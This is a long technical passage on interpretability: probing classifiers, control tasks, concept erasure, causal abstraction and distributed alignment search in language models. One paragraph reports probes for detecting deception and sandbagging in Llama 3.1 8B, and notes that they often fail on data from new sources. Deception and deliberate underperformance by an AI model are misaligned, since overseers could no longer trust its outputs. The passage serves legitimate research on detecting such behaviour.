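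High accuracy shows that this kind of probe can extract information about the label from the activations, on inputs like those in the dataset, but it doesn't show that the information is about the concept. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, but the activation is a single value that is 1 if the most recent noun is plural and −1 if it is singular. Half the subjects in the dataset are plural, and the most recent noun matches the subject in number in 95% of the sentences. The trained probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.95 when the activation is 1 and 0.05 when it is −1. Its accuracy is 95%, and the activation carries 0.71 bits of information about whether the subject is plural. But the probe gets "The man with the children" wrong, along with every other sentence in which the two nouns differ in number.

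### Comparing with an untrained network

An easy first control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang did this with ELMo, a language model from 2018 whose two main layers combine each word with its context. A linear probe trained to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. It reached 96.3% on an untrained layer that received the same word vectors, so nearly all of the accuracy was possible without anything the two main layers had learned. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a more flexible probe reached about 92% on the first trained layer and 86.5% on the untrained one.

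Comparing probes on trained and untrained layers keeps researchers from crediting training with information that the input already supplied. But equal accuracy doesn't show that training added nothing, because a probe can reach the same accuracy in different ways. In the ELMo comparison, the untrained layer received word vectors that ELMo had learned, so the results can't show where those vectors got their information.

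### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe that can identify words can reach high accuracy by memorising each word's usual part of speech, because most English words rarely change part of speech. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence, and trained probes to predict the tags. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

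On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its score on the real tags is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo organises parts of speech. For the layers that had nearly tied, the linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained one, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words when it read the trained layer.

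High selectivity doesn't rule out a correlate, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, goes too far in taking it as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. In the plural-subject example, a probe that reads a single 1 or −1 can't memorise random tags, so it would get about 50% on a control task with two tags. Its selectivity would be about 45 points even though it would still be reading the wrong noun.

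A control task rules out only the shortcut it imitates, so researchers have to design one for each shortcut they suspect. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on two open language models to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written-out reasoning will work when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by reading only the position. One control therefore gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, so position alone can't explain their performance, though another shortcut might. The average margin was 0.284 for probes trained on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for those trained on Qwen 2.5 7B, on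 a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Control tasks also rely on the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method, which uses a learned prompt to turn the language model itself into the probe, scored 74% on random part-of-speech tags. It therefore seemed the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper had found the opposite. Any probe does better on the control task when the activations make each word easy to identify, so low selectivity can reflect the activations as much as the probe.

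### How powerful should a probe be?

Hewitt and Liang prefer restricted probes because a flexible one can learn the task from its own training labels, by combining features that the network may never combine. Their hidden-layer probe often labelled the "Systems" in company names as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. They suspect it combined separate signs of a plural and of a proper noun. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

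A restricted probe can also miss information that is there. In finding grammatical dependencies from ELMo's activations, a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) reached 90.4%, while a probe with two hidden layers reached 94.7% under the same training conditions. With only the bilinear probe, the researchers would have underestimated what the activations contain.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information:

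I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − (the probe's average loss in bits).

The two sides of the bound differ by the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, so a better probe makes it tighter. On this view, learning the task is the same as finding the information.

Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that a perfect probe would measure a fact about language rather than about the network. Two different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so in principle one could reconstruct a sentence from its activations. The activations must then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The earlier example of a network that only stored its coin flips raised the same problem. When they compared BERT with word vectors that ignore context, they estimated that BERT contained more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages.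 In several languages their estimate for BERT was lower, which can't be true of the actual amounts, so even their strong probes had failed to extract all the information. They conclude that probing should measure how easily information can be extracted.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose such a measure. Imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version, the sender transmits the first t labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The description length is

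L = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a simple rule links activations to labels, the probe learns it early and the later blocks cost little. A probe that memorises has to pay for each new word.

Description length can reverse the ranking that accuracy gives. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random tags, but the real tags took 173 kilobits to transmit and the random ones 302. Without a probe, either set would take about 5,100 kilobits. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these vectors. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also shows a larger gap between trained and untrained networks. In another experiment, part-of-speech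 accuracy was 97.8% for a trained layer and 95.7% for an untrained one, but the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

The two sides of the dispute are largely answering different questions. Someone who wants to know whether any trace of a concept remains, for example to check that a network has discarded a person's gender, should use the strongest probe available. Someone who wants to match a concept to a variable that later layers can read should care more about ease of extraction, which description length measures better than accuracy does. Neither approach rules out a simple confound, in which the probe learns a variable that correlates with the concept. Once the probe in the plural example has learned its rule, 1,000 further labels take 286 bits to encode instead of 1,000, so the description is short even though the probe has learned the wrong variable. Researchers face the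 same dispute when they choose alignment maps for interventions.

### Breaking the confound

The direct remedy is a dataset in which the concept and its correlate vary independently. Adding sentences like "The man with the children" until the two nouns differ in number half the time would reduce the plural probe's accuracy to 50%. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that matters more for safety, in which a model that refuses a request might be responding to toxicity or only to the mention of particular demographic groups. To separate these, a researcher would need harmless requests that mention the groups and toxic ones that don't.

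Balancing the dataset as a whole may not be enough. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use a correlated feature even when the concept's own feature would give perfect accuracy. Suppose each activation has two coordinates, the first for a person's gender and the second for their profession. Four activations are equally common, (1, 1) and (3, −1) for women, and (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) for men. The first coordinate alone identifies gender perfectly, and profession is unrelated to gender overall. But a linear probe trained to keep its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points will weight the two coordinates equally. Its boundary is about 1.41 from the nearest points, whereas a boundary using only the gender coordinate would be 1 away.

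The probe goes wrong because the gender and profession labels match in the cases closest to the boundary. The usual training methods for linear classifiers tend towards the same solution if they run for long enough. A researcher therefore has to break the correlation among the cases near the boundary, as well as across the whole dataset. Researchers can only do this for correlates they have thought of.

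### Transfer to new data

Testing a probe on data from another source can expose correlates that nobody anticipated, because an accidental feature of one dataset may be missing from another. Recent results suggest that probes on language models often fail this test. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes to estimate how likely a model is to answer correctly. These probes worked reasonably well on new datasets within a subject, especially in mathematics, but not consistently across subjects, such as from factual questions to mathematics. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that probes for truth have failed even on simple negated statements.

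When a probe fails to transfer, the activations may lack a general version of the concept, or they may contain one but the probe picked the wrong directions. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found evidence of the second explanation in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained linear probes to detect deception and tested them on three datasets from other sources. They then restricted the probes to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations varied most. With the right components, the probes did nearly as well as ones trained on the test data itself. The directions that the original probes weighted heavily seemed to encode surface features of the training source.

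The hard part is choosing the components without seeing the test data. Yoo and Skapars had a language model compare the examples that activated each component most and least, and judge whether the difference looked like deception in general. On a dataset about insider trading, this closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and one trained on the test data. On a dataset about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, it closed only 25%. Even a probe that transfers well may be detecting a correlate that every dataset shares. If deceptive answers were longer in all of them, a probe for length would transfer well.

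### Encoded but not used

A probe could pass all these tests and still be reading information that doesn't affect the network's output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by changing the network's training data rather than the probe's. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the changed data a control dataset, as distinct from a control task.

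The networks were trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one control dataset every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Ravichander and colleagues trained one set of networks on this data and another on an equal amount of ordinary data, then probed both for tense. In one type of network, accuracy was 82.8% after training on the control dataset and 82.9% after ordinary training. Probing for whether the subject was singular or plural gave similar results, at 78.8% and 79.5%. The probe's training and test sets shared none of the words that carried the property, so memorising words couldn't explain the scores.

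Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In networks trained on the full dataset, starting from random vectors instead reduced the probe's accuracy for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above the 50% expected by chance, and with random vectors, accuracy was also almost the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

Training a network only on the past tense arguably gives it no reason to discard tense. Ravichander and colleagues therefore ran an artificial task in which networks compared the first letters of two strings, while the letter "c" appeared at random in half the strings. The letter's presence varied throughout training but was useless for the task. A probe still detected it at well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks. A network with spare capacity apparently retains some information it doesn't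 need.

A probe can also find information in the activations for words where the model doesn't use it. In *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček note that probes can detect whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural from BERT's activations for every word. When they intervened on those activations, they found that BERT used this information only from the subject and the words that agree with it. The usual probing scores didn't distinguish those words from the rest.

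### Erasing a concept

Harding's Use condition says that removing information about a concept should make the output worse in the expected way. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test. They train a linear probe for the concept, take the direction w that it reads, and subtract from each activation its component along that direction:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w.

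After researchers remove the direction a linear probe uses to read a concept, a new probe can usually find the concept along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeats the training and removal until no linear probe does better than always guessing the concept's most common value. Researchers then let the network continue from the altered activations.

Any damage to an activation might harm the output, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. The table gives their results for BERT's final layer, where activations have 768 dimensions. The task is to predict a word that is included in BERT's input, which BERT does with 94% accuracy when no directions are removed.

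| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
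| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the network doesn't need. Probes identified them more accurately than grammatical dependencies, but erasing the boundaries did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure, although six is too few to establish a general rule. The finding is also specific to this layer and task. When the task was to predict a hidden word, erasing phrase starts lowered BERT's accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing them in the middle layers had a larger effect than erasing them at the end.

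The result for grammatical dependency is much weaker evidence that BERT uses the concept, since removing 738 of 768 directions leaves little of the activation. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. In their version, random removal did more damage than INLP for both grammatical dependency and the finer parts of speech, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT used either. They then tried two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the line from the average activation of that class to the average of all the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the concept.

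With these methods, erasing fine-grained part-of-speech information lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 65% or 71%, while removing the same amount at random had almost no effect. Erasing dependency information lowered it to 79% or 87%. BERT therefore seems to use both kinds of information, or something closely correlated with them, but most of the collapse in the original experiment came from unintended damage to other information.

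#### When erasure takes other concepts with it

More precise removal doesn't show which concept the network was using. In the example with gender and profession, suppose the network uses only the profession coordinate. A researcher tries to erase gender by removing the direction that the probe found, which weights the two coordinates equally. The activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both become (0, 0), so they no longer distinguish the professions of half the people. The network's accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, as if it had been using gender. A second round of INLP would reduce every activation to zero. In a real network with hundreds of dimensions, removing a random direction would rarely lower accuracy as much, so the random control wouldn't reveal the mistake.

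Elazar and colleagues checked for this danger by supplying the correct value of the erased concept alongside the altered activation, then retraining the last stage of the network to see whether its performance recovered. Performance recovered fully for most properties but only to 74% for dependencies, which suggests that INLP had removed other information too. But recovery doesn't prove that only the concept was erased. After one round in the example, giving the network each person's gender would also restore their profession, because gender and profession agree in exactly the cases that were lost.

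Mean projection would do better in this example. The average activations for women and men are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so mean projection would remove only the gender coordinate. If cases where gender and profession agree were three times as common as the others, the averages would be (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), and it would also remove part of the profession coordinate. Mean projection therefore goes wrong when gender and profession are correlated overall, while a probe trained for the widest margin can go wrong even when they are not.

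Erasure can also remove too little. According to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), nonlinear probes can still recover a concept after linear erasure, and preventing this remains largely an open problem. The network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they might recover the concept too. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech categories from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. If erasing a concept doesn't affect the output, the network may not need the concept, or later layers may have rebuilt it from what was left.

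More thorough erasure is more likely to damage correlated concepts. *MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) tries to limit this by keeping each altered activation close to the region that activations from natural inputs occupy. One of its methods gave the best results so far on nonlinear erasure, in tests on 13 language models and on image representations. Staying in that region makes it less likely that the output changes merely because the activation is unlike any the network normally produces. But if two concepts nearly always occur together in natural inputs, the region contains few activations that have one without the other.

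## Intervening on a concept and limiting the maps allowed

Erasing a concept shows whether a network needs that information. In a more demanding test, a researcher gives the concept a different value and predicts exactly how the output should change. This requires a hypothesis about how the network uses the concept, written as a simple algorithm with the concept as one of its variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always give the same result.

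### When a network implements an algorithm

Researchers write the algorithm as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. To intervene on a variable, they ignore its rule, set it to a chosen value and compute the later variables as usual. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and researchers can intervene on them in the same way.

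Two functions connect the network to the algorithm. One, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The other, ω, translates interventions. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(network with i)) = Run(algorithm with ω(i)).

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call this condition "the fundamental rule of abstraction" and show that several definitions in the literature are special cases of it.

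In the simplest version, each variable of the algorithm has its own block of units in the network, and a function maps the block's state to the variable's value. The blocks can't overlap, and some units may belong to none of them. Under the definition in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), each value of the variable must correspond to at least one state of the block, and many states may correspond to the same value.

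### An interchange in the equality task

The standard example is hierarchical equality, the earlier task with two pairs of symbols, written (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4). An obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, B1 (whether x1 = x2) and B2 (whether x3 = x4), and answers "yes" if they are the same.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network that solves the task when every symbol is 0 or 1. Its first layer has four units, which compute max(x1 − x2, 0), max(x2 − x1, 0), max(x3 − x4, 0) and max(x4 − x3, 0). The first two units are both 0 if the first pair matches, and otherwise one of them is 1. The last two do the same for the second pair.

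To test whether the first two units carry B1, a researcher carries out an interchange intervention:

1. Choose a base input, such as 1110, and a source input, such as 0100.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give B1 the value it has for the source. The result is the predicted output.
3. Run the network on the source and record the first two units.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite the first two units with the recorded values, and let the later layers continue.
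5. Compare the network's output with the prediction.

| Run | First-layer units | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1110 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | match | differ | no |
| Source, 0100 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | differ | match | no |
| Base with B1 from the source | 0, 1, 1, 0 | differ | differ | yes |

The network answers "yes", as the algorithm predicts. This is good evidence because the answer to both original inputs is "no", so the intervention can't have produced the "yes" by copying either answer.

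Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests, over many bases and sources, in which the network gives the predicted output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller and colleagues, describes it as the typical measure of whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis says it should. An IIA score should be compared with the score from leaving the network alone. If each pair matches half the time, half of all sources have the same B1 as the base, so this baseline is 50%.

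### Learning the alignment map

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own units. Suppose a layer has only two units and stores B1 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and B2 along (−0.8, 0.6), with +1 for a match and −1 for a difference. The base above has the activation (1.4, 0.2), and the source has (−1.4, −0.2). Copying the first unit from the source gives (−1.4, 0.2), which is −0.68 along B1's direction and 1.24 along B2's. Both relations have flipped, so the answer is still "no" and the test fails. If the researcher instead rotates the activations so that each variable has its own coordinate, swaps B1's coordinate and rotates back, the result is (0.2, −1.4). This flips only B1, so the answer changes to "yes", as the test requires.

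Distributed alignment search (DAS), from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns such a rotation. More generally, it learns an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns an activation h into new coordinates z = φ(h). As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, these coordinates include a block for each variable in the algorithm and a further block for everything irrelevant to it. An interchange on concept C is then

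h′ = φ⁻¹(block C of φ(h of the source), all other blocks of φ(h of the base)).

Researchers freeze the network and adjust φ by gradient descent to minimize

L = −Σ log p(y | base, h′),

where y is the output that the algorithm predicts for each base and source, and p is the probability that the network gives it after the intervention. They then measure IIA on pairs left out of training. Unlike a probe, φ never learns from activations labelled with the concept's value. It learns only from what the network outputs after each swap.

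The original method requires researchers to set the size of each block in advance and search over sizes by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, Boundless DAS, that learns the sizes along with the map. It uses a mask of values between 0 and 1 that gradually selects which coordinates to swap.

The original DAS experiments found perfect alignments for equality and for lexical entailment (whether one word implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog"). The block for entailment could be broken down into representations of the individual words, but the block for equality could not be broken down into representations of the things compared. So even when a concept gets a perfect score, its block may hold finer variables from which later layers work out the concept.

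### How an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

A linear map can only rotate or stretch activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear. Geiger and colleagues show why this matters with a circuit for the equality task that has two intermediate variables. D1 records whether the first pair matches, and D2 is the final answer, computed directly from all four symbols. The circuit outputs D2 and never uses D1.

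We can now define φ so that it keeps D1 as B1 and sets B2 to "yes" only when D1 and D2 are equal. For the base 1110, D1 is "yes" and D2 is "no", so B2 is "no". Swapping in the source's B1, which is "no", and inverting the map changes D2 to "yes". The circuit then outputs "yes", as the two-step algorithm predicts. Its output also matches the algorithm's for every other pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%. This happens even though the circuit ignores D1, because φ⁻¹ compares B1 with B2.

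Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something like this is always possible. For any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some alignment map gives perfect IIA, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of text and of digital images.
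2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is true with probability 1 of transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding.
3. Every output can be reached from every layer. For each possible answer, there is some activation that makes the network give that answer without a tie.
4. The network is big enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
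5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers every interchange whose values come from real inputs, including those where an earlier interchange altered the source run.

The binary equality task shows how the proof works. It has 16 inputs, which we can number by reading each as a binary number, so the base 1110 is 14 and the source 0100 is 4. Suppose a network gives every input a different activation. First, let φ write the input's number into every coordinate. The coordinate assigned to B1 then determines B1 because it determines the whole input.

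An interchange now puts a 4 in B1's coordinate and leaves 14 in the others. No input produces this mixture, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any activation that isn't already taken. The mixture identifies both inputs, so we can work out that the algorithm predicts "yes" and send the mixture to an unused activation for which the network answers "yes". By the third assumption, some activation gives that answer, and small changes to it leave the answer the same, so uncountably many activations give it. Only countably many are taken, so an unused one is always available.

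The same construction works for a rival algorithm. When the symbols are 0 and 1, the right answer is "yes" whenever the number of 1s is even, so an algorithm that compares x1 with x3, and x2 with x4, gives the same answers as the original. If we take "x1 = x3" from the source 0100 and keep the rest of the base 1110, the rival predicts "no". A second map can send the mixture of 4 and 14 to an activation for which the network answers "no". Each algorithm gets perfect IIA under its own map, although the two predict different outputs for this swap.

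The hand-built network avoids this problem because it breaks the second assumption. Its first layer gives four zeros for both 1111 and 0011, but x1 equals x3 only in 1111, so no map could recover the rival algorithm's variable from that layer. Discarding information limits which algorithms fit, but trained networks often keep traces of information they don't need, as the probing experiments on verb tense showed.

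### What learned maps can fit

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tested three kinds. The identity map leaves activations unchanged and assigns whole units to each variable. The linear map rotates or reflects the activations. The nonlinear map is a neural network designed to be invertible.

They first trained networks with three hidden layers of 16 units on the equality task, representing each symbol as four real numbers. The networks were more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, IIA for B1 and B2 fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the linear result alone doesn't show that the network had merged the two relations by the third layer. IIA was over 80% with the most complex nonlinear maps even on networks with random weights, which had learned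 nothing about equality.

For one algorithm, which stores the first symbol, x1, as its only intermediate variable, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The activations apparently still contained the information, since 1,280,000 different inputs all produced different activations. But activations for inputs that agreed on both relations could be extremely close together. In the third layer, the closest such pair was about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for pairs that disagreed on at least one relation. A nonlinear map could exceed 99% IIA on 1,000 training interventions by memorising them, but it stayed below 55% on the full training set. So learned maps fall short of the theorem's result when the network makes the relevant differences too small.

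The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training. The task was indirect object identification. The model should continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name.

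Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. They also aligned the algorithm with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, though less accurately. A model can pass this test without being able to do the task because IIA measures only the outputs after an intervention, and the map can move activations to values that happen to make the model produce the right name.

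In saved copies of the 410-million-parameter model, alignment depended heavily on the map. The model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every step, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps followed the model's real ability most closely and came close to perfect only at the end. Nonlinear maps could also be slow to learn. In one run, the map's loss hardly moved between 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, so an early failure to align might reflect too little training of the map. In one of five versions of the model, Sutter and colleagues found no good alignment even though the model had learned the task, and they suspect that the map was poorly trained.

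### Choosing which maps to allow

These results leave researchers with what Sutter and colleagues call the nonlinear representation dilemma. Allowing only linear maps may cause researchers to miss concepts that a network stores in some other way, but allowing richer maps may lead them to find concepts that aren't there.

Linear maps can miss variables that are stored nonlinearly, at least in small networks. Geiger and colleagues describe recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence, that store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. If the same symbol occurs twice, both copies lie along one line, and no rotation separates them. However, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a causal variable stored nonlinearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that restricting maps to linear ones doesn't entirely prevent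 spurious successes.

Sutter and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear maps on networks trained to use a known algorithm. The task was to decide whether the statement "(x1 = x2 and x3 = x4) or (x3 = x4 and x5 = x6)" is true. One algorithm computes the two "and" clauses and combines them with "or". A shorter one computes whether x3 = x4 and whether either of the other pairs matches, then combines these two results with "and". The first network was trained to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer. With linear maps, that algorithm scored nearly perfectly in that layer and the shorter one scored about 75%. When the shorter algorithm was built in instead, it scored nearly perfectly and the first scored about 65%. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms scored nearly 100% in both networks. In this case, only the restriction to linear maps distinguished the algorithm in the network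 from one that merely gave the same answers.

#### Testing on new inputs

The map in the proof is a lookup table with no rule for inputs that aren't in it, which suggests requiring maps to work on new inputs. In the main language-model experiments, the test sentences were new but could include names from the training sentences. The nonlinear map passed this test on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model, but it no longer worked when Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for testing, so the earlier success was false. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored 100% with the different names, and a linear map did reasonably well.

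Generalising to new symbols can show that a network has learned something relevant to the task without showing which variables it uses. In the experiment with a known answer, every test input used newly drawn numbers, and the nonlinear maps for the wrong algorithm still worked. A stronger test would change the kind of input, like asking the child in the earlier example to compare arrows. Such tests are rare, partly because someone has to construct the examples carefully, as Mueller and colleagues note about tests of generality.

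#### Trading complexity against accuracy

Another proposal is to prefer the simplest map that achieves a good score. Sutter and colleagues point out that the probing literature never settled the same question about how powerful a probe should be. They can't formally justify concluding that language models store the indirect-object variable linearly, though they find the conclusion tempting because the scores of linear maps track the models' ability. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may partly learn the task.

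There is no agreed way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy, but researchers can try the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network and on a rival algorithm. If it succeeds there too, a high score on the original network is little evidence that the network represents the concept. When tested on familiar names, the eight-layer map did as well on the 410-million-parameter model before training as after, so its success showed almost nothing about the trained model. Linear maps passed the comparison with a rival algorithm in the known-answer experiment. But if a linear map fails and a nonlinear one succeeds even in the comparisons, researchers still can't tell whether the network lacks the concept or stores it nonlinearly.

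#### Separating implementation from explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but don't think it undermines causal abstraction. They argue that a perfect alignment, even under a strange map, lets someone fully control the network through the algorithm's variables, changing one while leaving the others alone and correctly predicting the result. If the aim is to explain a fixed set of responses from a fixed network, it is hard to see what more a causal explanation could offer. They are therefore willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any invertible map.

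They deny that every such claim explains much. People usually want to know what a network will do with inputs they haven't tried, after further training, or on a task whose boundaries are vague. A contrived map is little help with any of these. An algorithm is more useful if the states that carry it are part of how the network already works, because new inputs should then produce the right states without any change to the map. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. An altered version might, for example, give a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

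The point about control seems weaker than it sounds. Building the map in the proof requires already knowing what the algorithm predicts for every combination of inputs, so the resulting control reveals very little about the network. Such maps were learnable for the algorithms that compute equality relations, but not for the one that stores the first symbol. Geiger and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they say, as reassurance, that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them.

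Their demand that mappings generalise is more convincing, and a faithful mapping does so by definition. But researchers can't use it to decide which maps to try. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

### When several algorithms fit

Even with a sensible restriction on maps, a perfect score may not identify a single algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues examine whether interpretability methods give unique answers. They classify DAS as a "what-then-where" method because it starts with an algorithm and then searches for parts of the network that align with it. They find that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of that network.

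Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In the equality task, an algorithm that computes only B1 before the answer fits any network that the two-variable algorithm fits, because it describes the same process in less detail. But if one algorithm compares x1 with x2 and another compares x1 with x3, they describe the network as representing different concepts, and a researcher who tests only one of them won't notice the conflict. If researchers find the same variable in two subspaces, someone who wants to monitor or edit the concept has to know whether both matter.

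*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests only whether two networks share an algorithm, so there is no need to choose one. The method makes altered copies of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own altered copy than to those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. If neither the copy nor the other network is consistently closer, the score is 1, and the two networks probably work in the same way. If each network is always closer to its own copy, the score is 0.

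They tested this on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Six hand-coded versions used known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and each had 100 variants. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 for pairs that matched a sorting algorithm with a counting one. The score therefore also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

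Earlier studies of indirect object identification had found one mechanism in two sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, and a different one across the Pythia family. Sun and Toneva's similarity scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A researcher who finds a mechanism in a small Pythia model therefore has some reason to expect the same one in a model many times larger. But the method doesn't identify the mechanism, so it can't establish on its own that either network has a human concept. It also requires knowing which components are irrelevant to the task, and its measure of similarity assumes that linear differences between networks don't matter, which is again a choice about which maps to allow.

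### Comparing methods on a benchmark

Researchers used to test each new method on different tasks, which made it hard to know whether methods for locating concepts were improving. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares these methods on four tasks and five models. One part tests how well methods find the components and connections a model needs for a task. The other tests how well they locate a given variable of an algorithm in the model's activations, and scores them by whether swapping that variable changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

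DAS did best at locating variables. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to express activations as combinations of a few features that nobody specifies in advance, did no better than the model's individual units. DAS has an advantage when a researcher already has a variable in mind, because it learns from the outcomes of interventions like those used to score it in the benchmark. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful for discovering concepts that nobody has proposed.

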